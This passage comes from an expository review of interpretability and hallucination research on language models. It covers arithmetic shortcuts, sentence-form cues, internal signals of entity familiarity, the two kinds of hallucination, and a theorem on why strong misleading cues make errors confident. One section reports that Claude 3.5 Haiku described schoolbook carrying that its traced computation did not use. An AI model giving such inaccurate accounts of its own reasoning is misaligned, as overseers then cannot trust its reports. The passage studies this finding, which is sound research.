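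Two random digits add up to 9 only one time in ten, so the rule usually works. Gemma got 96.5% of sums right when adding two three-digit numbers. With more numbers, the possible carries are larger and harder to anticipate, and its accuracy fell to 37.6% for four numbers and 2.1% for six. These are small, older models, and newer ones will have different limits. A reader may also not notice when the rule stops working. 147 + 293 and 147 + 255 look equally easy, but the rule can fail on the second because its tens digits add up to 9.

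A model's accuracy can also depend on the question's format. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave Llama-3-8B the same multiplications in three formats. It got 97% right as Python code, 75% as equations and 65% as word problems, even though many of the most important neurons were the same in all three.

The researchers then took problems the model had solved as code or in words but failed as equations, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one. This fixed more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and at least 80% of the multiplications, while copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons fixed almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model uses one mechanism for all the formats and that it sometimes ends up in the wrong state. However, many of the shared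 neurons respond to the result of the calculation, so copying their activations comes close to copying the answer. The experiment shows that the last stage can work in any format if it receives the right input, but not what goes wrong earlier.

### When sentence form becomes a cue

The arithmetic rules are useful because digits and remainders constrain the answer. The form of a sentence usually doesn't, but it can still predict the answer in training data if people tend to phrase questions about one subject in the same way.

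Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (*Learning the Wrong Lessons*, 2025) tested this with *syntactic templates*, or sequences of parts of speech. For example, "Where is Paris located?" follows the template adverb, verb, name, participle. They varied the words, meaning and template separately to create five tests. The table shows an example question about Paris for each test and the accuracy of OLMo-2 13B, an open model, after the training described below.

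| Test | Illustration | In domain | Across domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: the wording from training | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym: new words, same meaning and template | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym: same template, opposite or broken meaning | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent: same template, random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
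| Paraphrase: same meaning, new template | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

"Where is Paris undefined?" has no sensible answer. A model that replies "France" may be relying on the form of the question, or it may link Paris with France in any sentence. The comparison across domains helps separate these explanations by putting a fact from one domain into a template from another. The model should still give the same answer if it has memorised a link between the two names, but not if its answer depends on the template.

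For the main experiment, Shaib and colleagues trained OLMo-2 models further on 21,606 examples about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each type of fact had its own template. A sentence about a country, for instance, stated that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" that country. They kept the wording vague so that it wouldn't reveal the subject.

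The 13B model's accuracy on exact templates fell from 0.94 to 0.40 when the template came from another domain. Accuracy fell similarly for the smaller models, from 0.93 to 0.42 for the 1B model and from 0.92 to 0.51 for the 7B model, so using a larger model didn't solve the problem. Within a domain, replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference.

The experiment shows that models readily learn sentence form as a cue, but a score of 0.40 doesn't mean that the model would get 60% of ordinary questions wrong. The wording was so vague that the template was often the only indication of which fact the researchers wanted. In one test across domains, the model had to complete a sentence about what the United Kingdom is associated with. The researchers expected "London" and marked the model's answer, "England", as wrong.

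The antonym test has a similar weakness. One of its sentences describes a place as perceived to "lack a superficial detachment with" its country, a double negative that means much the same as the original. Shaib and colleagues also report that a model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but in the disfluent test the 13B model gave the expected answer to only 13% of such nonsense within a domain. The template was rarely enough without reasonably normal words.

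Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they hadn't trained. One task was to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. With synonyms in the instructions, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 in domain and 0.48 across domains, and GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. But "in domain" meant the templates a model had already answered correctly with, and "across domains" meant the templates it had failed with. A model would probably do better on the first group even if it ignored syntax. The researchers also call their GPT-4o results speculative because they don't know whether the model's training included these templates.

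The researchers did not trace the neurons behind these answers, so their study doesn't show whether sentence-form cues work the same way as the arithmetic rules. In both cases, though, a pattern that helped on most training examples kept influencing the answer where it no longer applied.

### The model's account of its own method

The easiest way to look for the cue a model used is to ask it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku explained an answer with the computation that produced the answer. One of their questions was 36 + 59.

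The researchers first built an approximate copy of the model from *features*, units that are easier to interpret than neurons and often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then traced which features led to the answer and, in many of their examples, checked the result by changing those features in the real model.

For 36 + 59, the trace showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, using a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which led to a feature for sums near 92. The other worked out the last digit exactly, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

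When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same kinds of features as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude's explanation doesn't match its computation because it learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but learned to do arithmetic without any such guide.

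This is a single example, and the tracing method is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures only a small part of the computation, so they can't rule out a carrying step in the part they missed. But the problem extends beyond addition. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which models' explanations failed to describe the factors behind their decisions.

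A narrow rule can be useful well beyond the task where researchers find it. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model's predicted year changed to 1998.

A model can also use a shortcut and a sounder method at the same time. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude first identified Texas. When researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". They also found shortcut reasoning alongside these steps. Both led to "Austin", so it is impossible to tell from the answer alone how much each contributed.

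A model's explanation may not show how it reached its answer either. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces its explanation in a separate computation after the answer, and nothing guarantees that this computation draws on whatever produced the answer. A cue may still have influenced an explanation that doesn't mention it. Researchers have to examine the computation to find out whether it did.

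The mismatch is harmless for 36 + 59 because the answer is right and the method Claude described would also have produced it. It matters more when the learned rules fail. A model could get 147 + 255 wrong and then describe column addition, which gives the right answer when carried out correctly. The description would not reveal that the model had used a different method.

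## What recognising a familiar subject tells the model

A model that has learned almost nothing about a person can still produce a birthday for them, as DeepSeek-V3 did for Adam Kalai. An internal signal that the name was unfamiliar, present before the model answered, would help. Researchers have found such a signal in several families of models. It separates famous names from obscure or invented ones very well, and in some models it affects whether they answer at all. But models also make mistakes about people who appear often in their training text, and the signal is much less useful for catching those.

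### Directions for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the signal in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the models for facts about each one. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest.

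They then examined the activations at the last token of each name with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector **x** as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

**x** ≈ **b** + Σ *a*_j **d**_j, summed over the directions *j*

Each **d**_j is a direction, *a*_j is how active it is, and **b** is a constant. Training penalises both inaccurate sums and sums that use many directions, so nearly all the *a*_j are zero for any given token. The few active directions often correspond to concepts that people can recognise.

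The researchers scored each direction by taking the share of known names on which it was active and subtracting the share of unknown names. To find directions that worked for any type of subject, they ranked each by its lowest score across the four types. The highest-ranked directions were in the middle layers. One was active on Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The "unknown" directions were also more active on 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended.

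Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these directions affect behaviour by steering the chat version of the 2B model. Without steering, the model refused some of 100 questions about unknown subjects. Adding the "unknown" direction raised refusals to almost 100% and also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss, but reduced refusals only slightly across all 100 questions.

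These pushes were about twice the size of the model's own activation vectors, so they show that the direction can control refusal but not that it normally does. A different test gives more convincing evidence that it normally does. When the researchers edited the model's weights so that no layer could write to the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B.

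The researchers found the directions with autoencoders trained on the base model, which had only learned to predict text. The model learned to refuse later, in post-training, which therefore seems to have connected refusal to a signal that already existed. The signal also affects recall. Some attention heads fetch facts about a subject by attending to its name, and they attended less to known names when the researchers added the "unknown" direction.

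A model can recognise a subject without knowing the answer, so Ferrando and colleagues also searched for directions that separated right answers from wrong ones. The best direction in an earlier 2B Gemma chat model reached an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown facts. The AUROC test included both known and unknown subjects, so familiarity may account for part of the score.

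### A refusal that recognition switches off

Anthropic found a related arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, almost any question activates a group of features that leads Claude to say it lacks information, but features for known subjects suppress this group. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the known-subject features are active and Claude answers "basketball". The name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them enough, so Claude declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude said that Batkin plays chess.

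The arrangement fails when Claude recognises a name but lacks the fact in question. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several known-subject features were active, although less than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. Asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on the team that ran the experiment, Claude said it couldn't confidently name a paper.

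This account is incomplete, because activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan. The interventions that did work were much stronger than the features' natural activity. The Karpathy case is also only one example, so finding out how often recognition goes with a wrong answer would take many questions and some way to sort the errors.

### Errors that use the subject and errors that don't

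Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted a model's errors by how much they depended on the subject of the question. One of their examples is the sentence "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of". A model with no information about Johnston might complete it with "Portland", a guess that would suit almost any American name. They call this an *unassociated hallucination*, because the answer has little to do with the subject.

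A model has read a great deal about Barack Obama, and much of it mentions Chicago. If it says that Obama was born in Chicago, it is using a real association to give a wrong answer, since Obama was born in Honolulu. This is an *associated hallucination*. The same association gives the right answer when the question is where Obama taught law. (The paper uses "studied in the city of Chicago" as its correct example, but Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mistake illustrates the problem rather well.)

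The test questions asked only for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, using facts from Wikidata. For each wrong answer, the researchers ran the model again and blocked attention to the tokens of the person's name. If this barely changed the model's predictions, the model had not been relying on the name.

They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* is the model's probability distribution over next tokens in the normal run, *Q* is the distribution with the name blocked, and *M* is the average of the two, then

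JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*), summed over all tokens

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The researchers used the average divergence for correct answers as a threshold. They classified errors with a higher divergence as associated and the rest as unassociated.

| Answers | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
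| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |
| Total | 12,293 | 12,293 |

About 16% of LLaMA's errors counted as associated. That share depends heavily on the threshold, which is strict. The threshold is an average, so some correct answers must fall below it too, and an error can rely moderately on the subject and still count as unassociated.

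The test also can't show what the model had learned about a person. A surname is a strong clue to the father's name, so hiding it could change the model's guess even for someone it had learned nothing about. A later section describes a controlled experiment that uses surnames to create misleading associations.

### How well detectors separate the two

Cheang and colleagues' central claim is that associated hallucinations and correct answers come from nearly the same internal process, but some of their evidence follows from how they sorted the errors. They found that information flowed from the name to the end of the prompt about as strongly for associated hallucinations as for correct answers. However, they had selected those errors because blocking that flow changed the predictions. They acknowledge this and offer, as an independent check, a test in which they corrupted the activations on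 the name itself. That test isn't fully independent, because a name can affect the end of the prompt only through attention.

Other measurements have less of this problem. In LLaMA, activation vectors on the name were about as long for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, and about 5% shorter in the middle layers for unassociated ones. By layer 25, the average cosine similarity between last-token activations from different questions was about 0.2 both among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, but about 0.5 among unassociated ones. With little information arriving from the name, the last-token activations probably reflect mostly the wording of the question, which was the same for many people.

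The researchers then tried to detect each type of error. They trained probes on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested them on 200 of each, repeating this with five random splits. They also tested simple scores, such as the probability of the answer token. The table gives AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B. The last row comes from a separate test with five sampled answers per question.

| Signal | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
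|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's activations | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the name's activations | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The answer's probability and the person's popularity were no better than chance at detecting associated hallucinations. A developer who saw only the middle column would instead conclude that the model can detect gaps in its knowledge.

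The sorting method probably exaggerates this difference. Hiding the name can change a model's predictions more when the model puts most of its probability on one answer than when it spreads its probability across many. The blocking test therefore tends to put confident errors in the associated group, so it isn't surprising that a signal based on confidence fails to find them. The probes' scores of 0.58 to 0.69 are also above chance, so the activations carry some information.

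However, the setup made detection easier than it would be in practice. The researchers trained each probe on a single type of error, while a developer would face both at once. When they trained on a mixture, detection of unassociated hallucinations fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

### Popular subjects and training to refuse

Cheang and colleagues divided people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views, a rough measure of how often each person appears in training data. In the least popular group, LLaMA got 5% of questions right, and 94% of its answers were unassociated hallucinations. In the most popular group, it got 52% right, while 34% of its answers were unassociated hallucinations and 14% were associated hallucinations.

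The error rate roughly halves for familiar subjects, but the remaining errors are harder to catch because a larger share of them are associated hallucinations. These made up about 1% of the errors in the least popular group and 29% in the most popular one. Even among the most popular people, unassociated hallucinations were more than twice as common as associated ones, so a model doesn't always draw on what it learned about a famous person.

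The researchers also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had produced unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations. It refused only 28% of those that had led to associated hallucinations, which was no higher than the 29.5% it refused of those it had answered correctly.

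Training directly on associated hallucinations didn't solve this. The model then refused 33% of new questions of that type and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to activations for associated hallucinations depending on the particular person, which leaves no shared pattern for the model to learn. The researchers tested two fairly small models on short factual completions, and a larger model or a different training method might do better.

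### Familiarity in newer models

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, also found a gap between recognising a subject and getting the facts right. Brzezinka asked four Polish models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, to describe 42 famous athletes, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones in one sentence each. Probes on the activations just before the answer separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. Another measure, based on how concentrated the activations were, separated famous athletes from obscure ones nearly as well, so the signal wasn't simply a reaction to odd made-up names.

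The smallest model recognised the famous athletes about as well as the largest did, but it described them correctly much less often. Brzezinka sampled five answers per athlete and counted how many of the 42 famous athletes each model described correctly all five times. From the smallest model to the largest, the counts were 0, 2, 10 and 19. The grading was harsh, because it also failed some answers that a length limit had cut short. A more lenient grader gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. Small models often identified an athlete correctly but added a false achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

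Within the group of famous athletes, the activations did not consistently distinguish right answers from wrong ones. One probe on the largest model reached 0.93, but only nine athletes in that test had wrong answers, so Brzezinka treats the result as suggestive. The models also almost never acted on whether they recognised an athlete, refusing in only two of 2,520 answers, although two thirds of those answers were about obscure or invented athletes.

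*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), a follow-up, covered twelve models and 1,440 people and places. It found that familiarity is a matter of degree, at least in models with extra training on Polish. Their familiarity scores rose with a subject's Wikipedia page views, with average correlations between 0.28 and 0.57. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models, which had no particular focus on Polish, the correlation was at most 0.11. Their activations still separated real names from invented ones, but hardly distinguished a Polish celebrity from a minor local figure.

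Familiarity does help to predict errors when it varies this widely. Bielik-11B, the largest of the four models in the first study, answered correctly 6% of the time about the least-viewed tenth of subjects and 68% of the time about the most-viewed tenth. A probe trained to tell real subjects from invented ones scored 0.93 on that task and 0.76 at predicting which real subjects the model would mostly get wrong. The probe still helped predict these errors after Brzezinka accounted for page views. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between sampled answers, scored 0.81 on the same errors but needed five answers.

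Whether a model acts on familiarity seems to depend on its post-training. Of the four largest models, only Gemma-4-12B ever refused, and Brzezinka could raise or lower its refusal rate by steering along a familiarity direction. Refusals about famous athletes rose from 24% to 100%, and refusals about obscure and invented ones fell from 73% to zero. Without steering, Gemma refused more than half of the questions about real people but only 3% of those about cities, so it seems to have learned a general caution about biographies. The other three models never refused in 1,600 answers each, even though their activations separated real subjects from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93.

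A refusal can also have little to do with recognition. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), a recent date predicted refusal better than a lack of knowledge did. Kazei gave Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all of those named a year. All 147 refusals were on questions about these later events. The model refused none of the 153 obscure questions about earlier events, though it got about two thirds of them wrong. For instance, it confidently named the wrong winner of the 1968 Academy Award for Best Actor.

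Steering experiments need careful grading for a related reason. Kazei could make Qwen begin nearly every answer with words typical of a refusal, but only about a third of those answers were real refusals. Forcing the opening word without changing any activations worked just as well. Steering the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left the right answers unchanged. The steering direction controlled how the model started its reply but added no knowledge.

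### The human feeling of knowing

People also judge whether they know something before they can recall it. Someone who can't name the capital of Australia may still feel sure of recognising it in a list. Psychologists call this a *feeling of knowing*. In Asher Koriat's account, people infer it from clues rather than reading it directly from memory. One clue is *cue familiarity*, or how familiar the terms of the question are. Another is *accessibility*, or how much comes to mind, right or wrong, when they try to answer.

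A famous name would give a person both clues, because it is familiar and brings plenty to mind, some of it irrelevant to the question. Obama and Chicago fit this description well. But the comparison covers only what the two signals depend on, so it doesn't show that models and people use the same mechanism, or that a model feels anything.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, start from Koriat's account and make the same reservation. They asked seven open models whether each could answer a question correctly, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This judgement was barely better than chance in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with an AUROC of 0.52, but reached 0.82 in the 32-billion-parameter version.

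The researchers then taught the models new facts. All seven answered more questions correctly afterwards, but six became worse at judging which ones they could answer. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accuracy rose by 12 points while the AUROC of its judgements fell from 0.74 to 0.52.

Koriat's accessibility clue may also have a parallel in language models. Fu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write out solutions to mathematics problems and asked it at various points whether it could solve them. The more it had written, the closer its answers moved to a firm yes or no. But the researchers compared these answers with the model's own final verdict, not with whether the solution was right, so the result shows that the model grew more certain but not whether its answers were accurate.

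A feeling of knowing is useful to people because the answer is often in memory, and this seems to be true of models too. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when shown the passage leading up to it. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. For example, a model might say where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club.

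GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without written reasoning. The reversed questions were harder for models, but not when they could choose the answer from a list. The strongest models stored popular facts only a few points more often than rare ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. So when a subject is unfamiliar to these models, the fact is often stored but hard to recall.

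A model can get a question wrong even when traces of the right answer are present inside it. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked inside models with up to 14 billion parameters as they got factual questions wrong. In a substantial share of cases, the middle layers ranked the first token of the right answer above the wrong alternatives the researchers compared it with, but the model output a different token. Boosting the right token to its level in successful answers made most of the models output it in the majority of failures. Most of the full answers were still wrong, so a trace of the right answer inside a model doesn't mean the model can produce it.

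An unfamiliar subject is therefore a stronger sign that the model's answer is wrong than a familiar subject is that it's right. In Cheang and colleagues' least popular group, a developer who sent every question to a search engine would have caught 95 errors for every five correct answers checked unnecessarily. In the most popular group, even a perfect detector of unassociated hallucinations would have removed only 34 of every 100 answers, and 14 of the remaining 66, about one in five, would still have been wrong.

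## Why strong misleading associations make errors confident

Cheang and colleagues found errors driven by real associations, such as Obama's with Chicago, in models trained on ordinary text. They couldn't control how strongly a model had learned an association, or be sure what else it had learned about the person. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) avoided these problems by inventing the people. They chose how well a surname predicted facts about its owner, trained models on the profiles, and measured how detection, recall and refusal changed as the surname became a better predictor.

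### Surnames that predict a birthplace

Wang and colleagues generated 20,000 fictional people, each with a first, middle and last name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, subject, employer and the employer's city. They set aside 10,000 of these people for testing and described each of the other 10,000 in 50 wordings. They trained small models, similar in design to GPT-2, on the descriptions, and then trained them to answer questions about 5,000 of the people described.

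A hidden rule paired surnames with attributes, and a number ρ (rho) set how often the rule applied. If the rule pairs Howell with Camden, New Jersey, a person named Howell gets Camden as a birth city with probability ρ, and otherwise gets a random city from the full list. At ρ = 0 the surname gives no clue to the city, and at ρ = 0.9 it predicts the city correctly slightly more than nine times in ten.

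To test detection, the researchers took 2,000 people from the training data and changed their middle names to create people who weren't in it. Gracie Tessa Howell, for example, might become Gracie Marie Howell. The model answered birthplace questions about both groups, and each detector had to tell the two sets of answers apart.

One detector was *perplexity*, which is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*) for an answer of *N* tokens with probabilities *p*. Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and higher if the model is less confident. Two other detectors measured the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, one of them within a sliding window of text. The last two were a score computed from the model's attention patterns and a linear probe on its activations.

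Some of these detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but all got worse as ρ rose, and most were no longer useful at 0.9. The models also gave the surname's paired city more often for people they had never seen. The same thing happened when the researchers added the profiles to the training of SmolLM2-1.7B, a model already trained on ordinary text, so the failure isn't limited to tiny models trained only on invented biographies.

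Detection gets harder as ρ rises because guesses become almost as confident as memories. Suppose there are 100 possible cities. At ρ = 0, a model should give each city a 1% probability for an unseen Howell, while it can give nearly 100% to the city of a person it remembers. At ρ = 0.9, it should give Camden about 90% for an unseen Howell, so the gap between remembering and guessing shrinks from about 99 points to about 10.

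A threshold of 95% would still separate the two groups if the model had a perfect memory. The trained models' memory evidently fell short of this. One likely reason is that a strong rule reduces the benefit of remembering individuals. If the surname already gives the right city for nine in ten Howells, storing Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace separately barely improves the model's predictions.

A question template can be a misleading cue, just as a name can. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues tied one template to questions about a particular attribute, much as Shaib and colleagues tied sentence forms to subjects. Perplexity's AUROC started at about 1.0 and collapsed as this link grew stronger.

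### Refusing the wrong people

Wang and colleagues also trained models to answer "I don't know" to questions about unseen people. These examples made up 12% of the fine-tuning data, and the names in them followed the same distribution as the known names, so a model couldn't succeed by refusing unusual names. The researchers then tested each model on 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown people.

As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people, inventing facts instead, and also answered fewer questions about known people correctly. The paper describes the second effect as suppressed recall, but its appendix shows that almost all the lost answers were refusals. The models rarely gave a wrong answer about a known person. Both the invented facts and the unnecessary refusals would follow if the models became worse at distinguishing people who were in their training data from people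 who weren't.

Larger models did no better, at least between 100 million and 1 billion parameters. This is weak evidence about much larger systems. Even the smallest model probably had more than enough capacity for 10,000 short profiles, so extra parameters may have helped little.

Learning to refuse questions about some attributes of unknown people also did not stop a model from answering questions about the others, even at ρ = 0. These small models seem not to have connected refusal to anything as general as the "unknown" direction that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma.

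### When a correct guess counts as a hallucination

The detection test includes questions about people who don't exist, such as Gracie Marie Howell, so no answer about her birthplace can be true or false. Wang and colleagues count every answer about such a person as a hallucination. If they had assigned her a birthplace by the same rule, a model that answered "Camden" at ρ = 0.9 would have been right about 90% of the time.

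The synthetic experiment measures whether a detector can tell a memory from an inference, not whether it can tell a right answer from a wrong one. These two tasks differ most at high ρ, where inferences are usually right. For real questions, the researchers compared each answer with the true one, so a lucky guess counted as correct. The paper uses the same word in both cases.

There is a case for the stricter label. Someone who asks where a person was born usually wants a recorded fact, and a guess based on the surname isn't one, even if it's right. A reference book that filled its gaps this way would be unreliable in an important sense even if 90% of the invented entries were correct. But a developer can't use the surname experiment to find out how many wrong answers will reach users.

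### The same cue in two populations

Suppose a model has learned that 90% of people whose surnames end in -kov were born in Russia (the numbers here are invented). It is asked where 1,000 such people were born, with no other information about them, and each time it answers "Russia" with a confidence of 0.9. Of these answers, 900 are right, and the 100 wrong ones have the same confidence as the rest.

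The model is perfectly calibrated, and nobody who knew only the surnames could do better. But all 1,000 answers have the same score, so no threshold can separate the 100 errors from the correct answers.

Now suppose the model is asked about 1,000 people from a group that includes many Bulgarians, whose surnames often have the same ending. Only 300 of the 1,000 were born in Russia. The cue is the same, so the model gives the same answer with the same confidence.

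| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in each answer | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Share of answers correct | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.60 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.57 |

The difference matters if errors carry a penalty. Under the scoring rule Kalai and colleagues proposed, with a required confidence of 75%, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. On average, the model would gain 0.6 points per answer in the first group and lose 1.8 in the second, but its confidence would be high enough for it to answer in both.

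Wang and colleagues call a correlation spurious if it is coincidental or if some outside factor produces it. By that definition, the link between surname and birthplace is spurious in both groups, because family history affects both surname and birthplace, and the surname doesn't cause the birthplace. The surname is still a very good guide to birthplace in the first group. It is a worse guide in the second because the population is different, even though the surname is the same.

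"Spurious" thus covers two separate complaints about a cue: that it doesn't cause the answer, and that it doesn't predict the answer among the people in question. Only the second makes the confidence wrong. Kahneman and Klein treated the validity of a cue as a property of the environment, which fits this case better than calling the cue itself good or bad. (The next section covers a similar change, in which a prompt gives a familiar word a new meaning.)

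Knowing which group a person came from would help the model. If it used that information to lower its confidence to 0.3 for the second group, it would be perfectly calibrated again, and its AUROC over all 2,000 answers would rise from 0.5 to 0.81. The whole improvement would come from telling the groups apart, because the model still couldn't rank any two people within the same group.

A model can report its own state accurately and still mislead people in the second group. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that a model's expressed confidence should reflect how likely it is to give the same answer again, and that users can act on this "regardless of whether the model is ultimately correct". A model that expressed 90% confidence and answered "Russia" in nine samples out of ten would meet that standard in both groups, but a user who acted on that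 confidence in the second group would be wrong 70% of the time.

### A theorem about confidence thresholds

The surname experiment shows that detection fails in some trained models. Wang and colleagues also prove that it must fail in a simplified setting, where a predictor learns to label points on a sphere as +1 or −1.

In the sphere's *correlated* regions, which cover roughly a share ρ of it, position predicts the label very well, since 99% of points on one side are labelled +1 and 99% on the other are labelled −1. In the remaining *noisy* region, each label is a coin toss, so a model can reliably get a point right only by memorising it. The correlated regions are like the surnames that follow the rule, and the noisy region is like the people whose names reveal nothing.

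The predictor is a form of *kernel regression*, which labels a new point *x* by its similarity to the *N* training points:

*f*(*x*) = Σ *a*_i *k*(*x*, *x*_i), summed over the training points *x*_i

The kernel *k* measures similarity, and the weights *a*_i are chosen so that *f* reproduces every training label exactly, including the 1% of exceptions. The sign of *f*(*x*) is the answer and its size is the confidence. A detector flags an answer as a hallucination if the confidence is below a threshold τ.

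With enough training data, the prediction for a new point approaches the average label in that region of the sphere. The average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98 in the +1 region, −0.98 in the −1 region, and 0 in the noisy region. An unseen point in a correlated region therefore gets a confidence close to 0.98, so it eventually passes any fixed threshold below 0.98. The detector works as intended only in the noisy region, where confidence in unseen points is close to zero.

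The labelling issue from the surname experiment also applies here. A score of 0.98 on this scale corresponds to a probability of 0.99, and 99% of unseen points in a correlated region do have the predicted label, so the confidence is exactly right. The theorem still counts these answers as undetected hallucinations because the predictor hasn't seen the points, although only 1% of the answers are wrong.

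The predictor outputs exactly +1 or −1 for every training point, so a confidence threshold of 0.99 could in principle separate memories from inferences. But the 0.02 gap between the two depends entirely on the 1% of exceptions the researchers built in, and a real model's confidence would probably vary by more than that between remembered facts.

Wang and colleagues compare this predictor with two others. If they penalise complicated functions during training, the predictor smooths over the coin tosses and loses confidence even in noisy points it has seen, so the detector also flags facts from the training data. If they make the kernel extremely narrow, the predictor memorises every training point and outputs zero almost everywhere else. Detection is then trivial, but the predictor has learned nothing it can apply to new cases. The main theorem covers the case in between, *benign overfitting*,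 where a predictor memorises its noisy training data and still does well on new points.

The theorem assumes that similarity depends only on the difference between two points and changes smoothly, that the function to be learned is smooth enough for the kernel to represent, and that no two training points coincide. Benign overfitting must also occur, and the paper gives two ways to ensure it. Either the number of dimensions grows with the data at a suitable rate, or the kernel combines a broad similarity measure with a very narrow spike that memorises the training data. The theorem is stated for every point in a correlated region, but the last step of the proof uses Markov's inequality, which only limits how many points can be far from the average. The proof therefore establishes the result for most points and could leave some exceptions.

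Kernel regression is relevant because an extremely wide neural network, trained in a particular way from small initial outputs, behaves like kernel regression with a kernel determined by the network's architecture. But language models have finite width, and they change how they represent text as they learn, which a fixed kernel can't do. They also choose among many thousands of tokens instead of two labels, and they go through post-training. The theorem therefore gives a good reason to expect confident guesses wherever a cue is strong, but it doesn't prove anything about a particular language model. It also covers only the predictor's output, so it can't rule out a useful signal inside a model.

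### Co-occurrence as a stand-in for a misleading cue

Nobody can set ρ for a model trained on a large part of the internet. To test real models, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and estimated the strength of each association from Wikipedia. They asked every question ten times, took the most common answer, and had a language model pick out the people, places and other entities in the question. They then computed the overlap between the articles that mention the question's entities and the articles that mention the answer's:

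*J* = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention either)

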